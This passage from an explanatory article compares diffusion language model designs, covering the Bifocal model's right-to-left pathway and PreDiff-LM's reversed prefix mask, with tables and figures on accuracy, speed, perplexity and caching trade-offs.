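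*Bifocal Diffusion Language Models*, from Meta and the University of North Carolina, tries to keep both advantages. It leaves the attention causal and adds a second pathway after every fourth layer, which runs through the text from right to left and carries a compressed summary of the later words. The researchers converted Qwen3-1.7B into three diffusion models, each with 60 billion tokens of further training, and measured their speed with eight requests at a time.

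| Model | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Tokens per second, 512-token prompt | Tokens per second, 4,096-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3, one token at a time | – | 404 | 362 |
| Diffusion, fully visible | 46.7 | 483 | 53 |
| Diffusion, causal | 44.6 | 1,356 | 732 |
| Diffusion, causal with right-to-left pathway | 47.7 | 1,154 | 683 |

With long prompts, full visibility made the diffusion model almost seven times slower than the original. But for single requests with a 512-token prompt, it was the fastest of the four because the processor had unused capacity.

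The accuracy results are less clear. The fully visible model scored 16% on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions where guessing would give 25%. Excluding OpenBookQA, the fully visible model averages 51.9% and the model with the extra pathway averages 51.1%. Both are still well ahead of the causal model, at 47.5%, so seeing words to the right seems to help.

The new design solves the caching problem only within a single answer. The right-to-left pathway also covers the prompt, so the vectors stored for the start of the prompt depend on its end. If the user added another turn, a new right-to-left pass would change those vectors, and the model would have to recompute its cache or treat the earlier turns as closed blocks.

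*PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse of a prefix mask. The prompt stays causal, and the answer positions can all attend to one another. Because the prompt can't attend to the answer, its vectors don't change as the model generates the answer. The mask was mainly meant to preserve what a causal model had learned about processing prompts. In a model initialized from GPT-2 Medium, it gave a perplexity of 28.7 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 34.1 when all positions could attend to one another. The paper describes this test as unconditional. If that means there was no prompt, the two masks were identical during the test and the gain must have come from training.

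An ordinary causal version of GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned on the same data, reached a perplexity of 18.9. The diffusion model was also slower at the 32 steps that Yao and colleagues used for their main results, producing 450 tokens per second compared with 1,120 for GPT-2 Medium with a key-value cache. Cutting the number of steps to eight raised its speed to 1,800 tokens per second, but its perplexity rose to 35.4.
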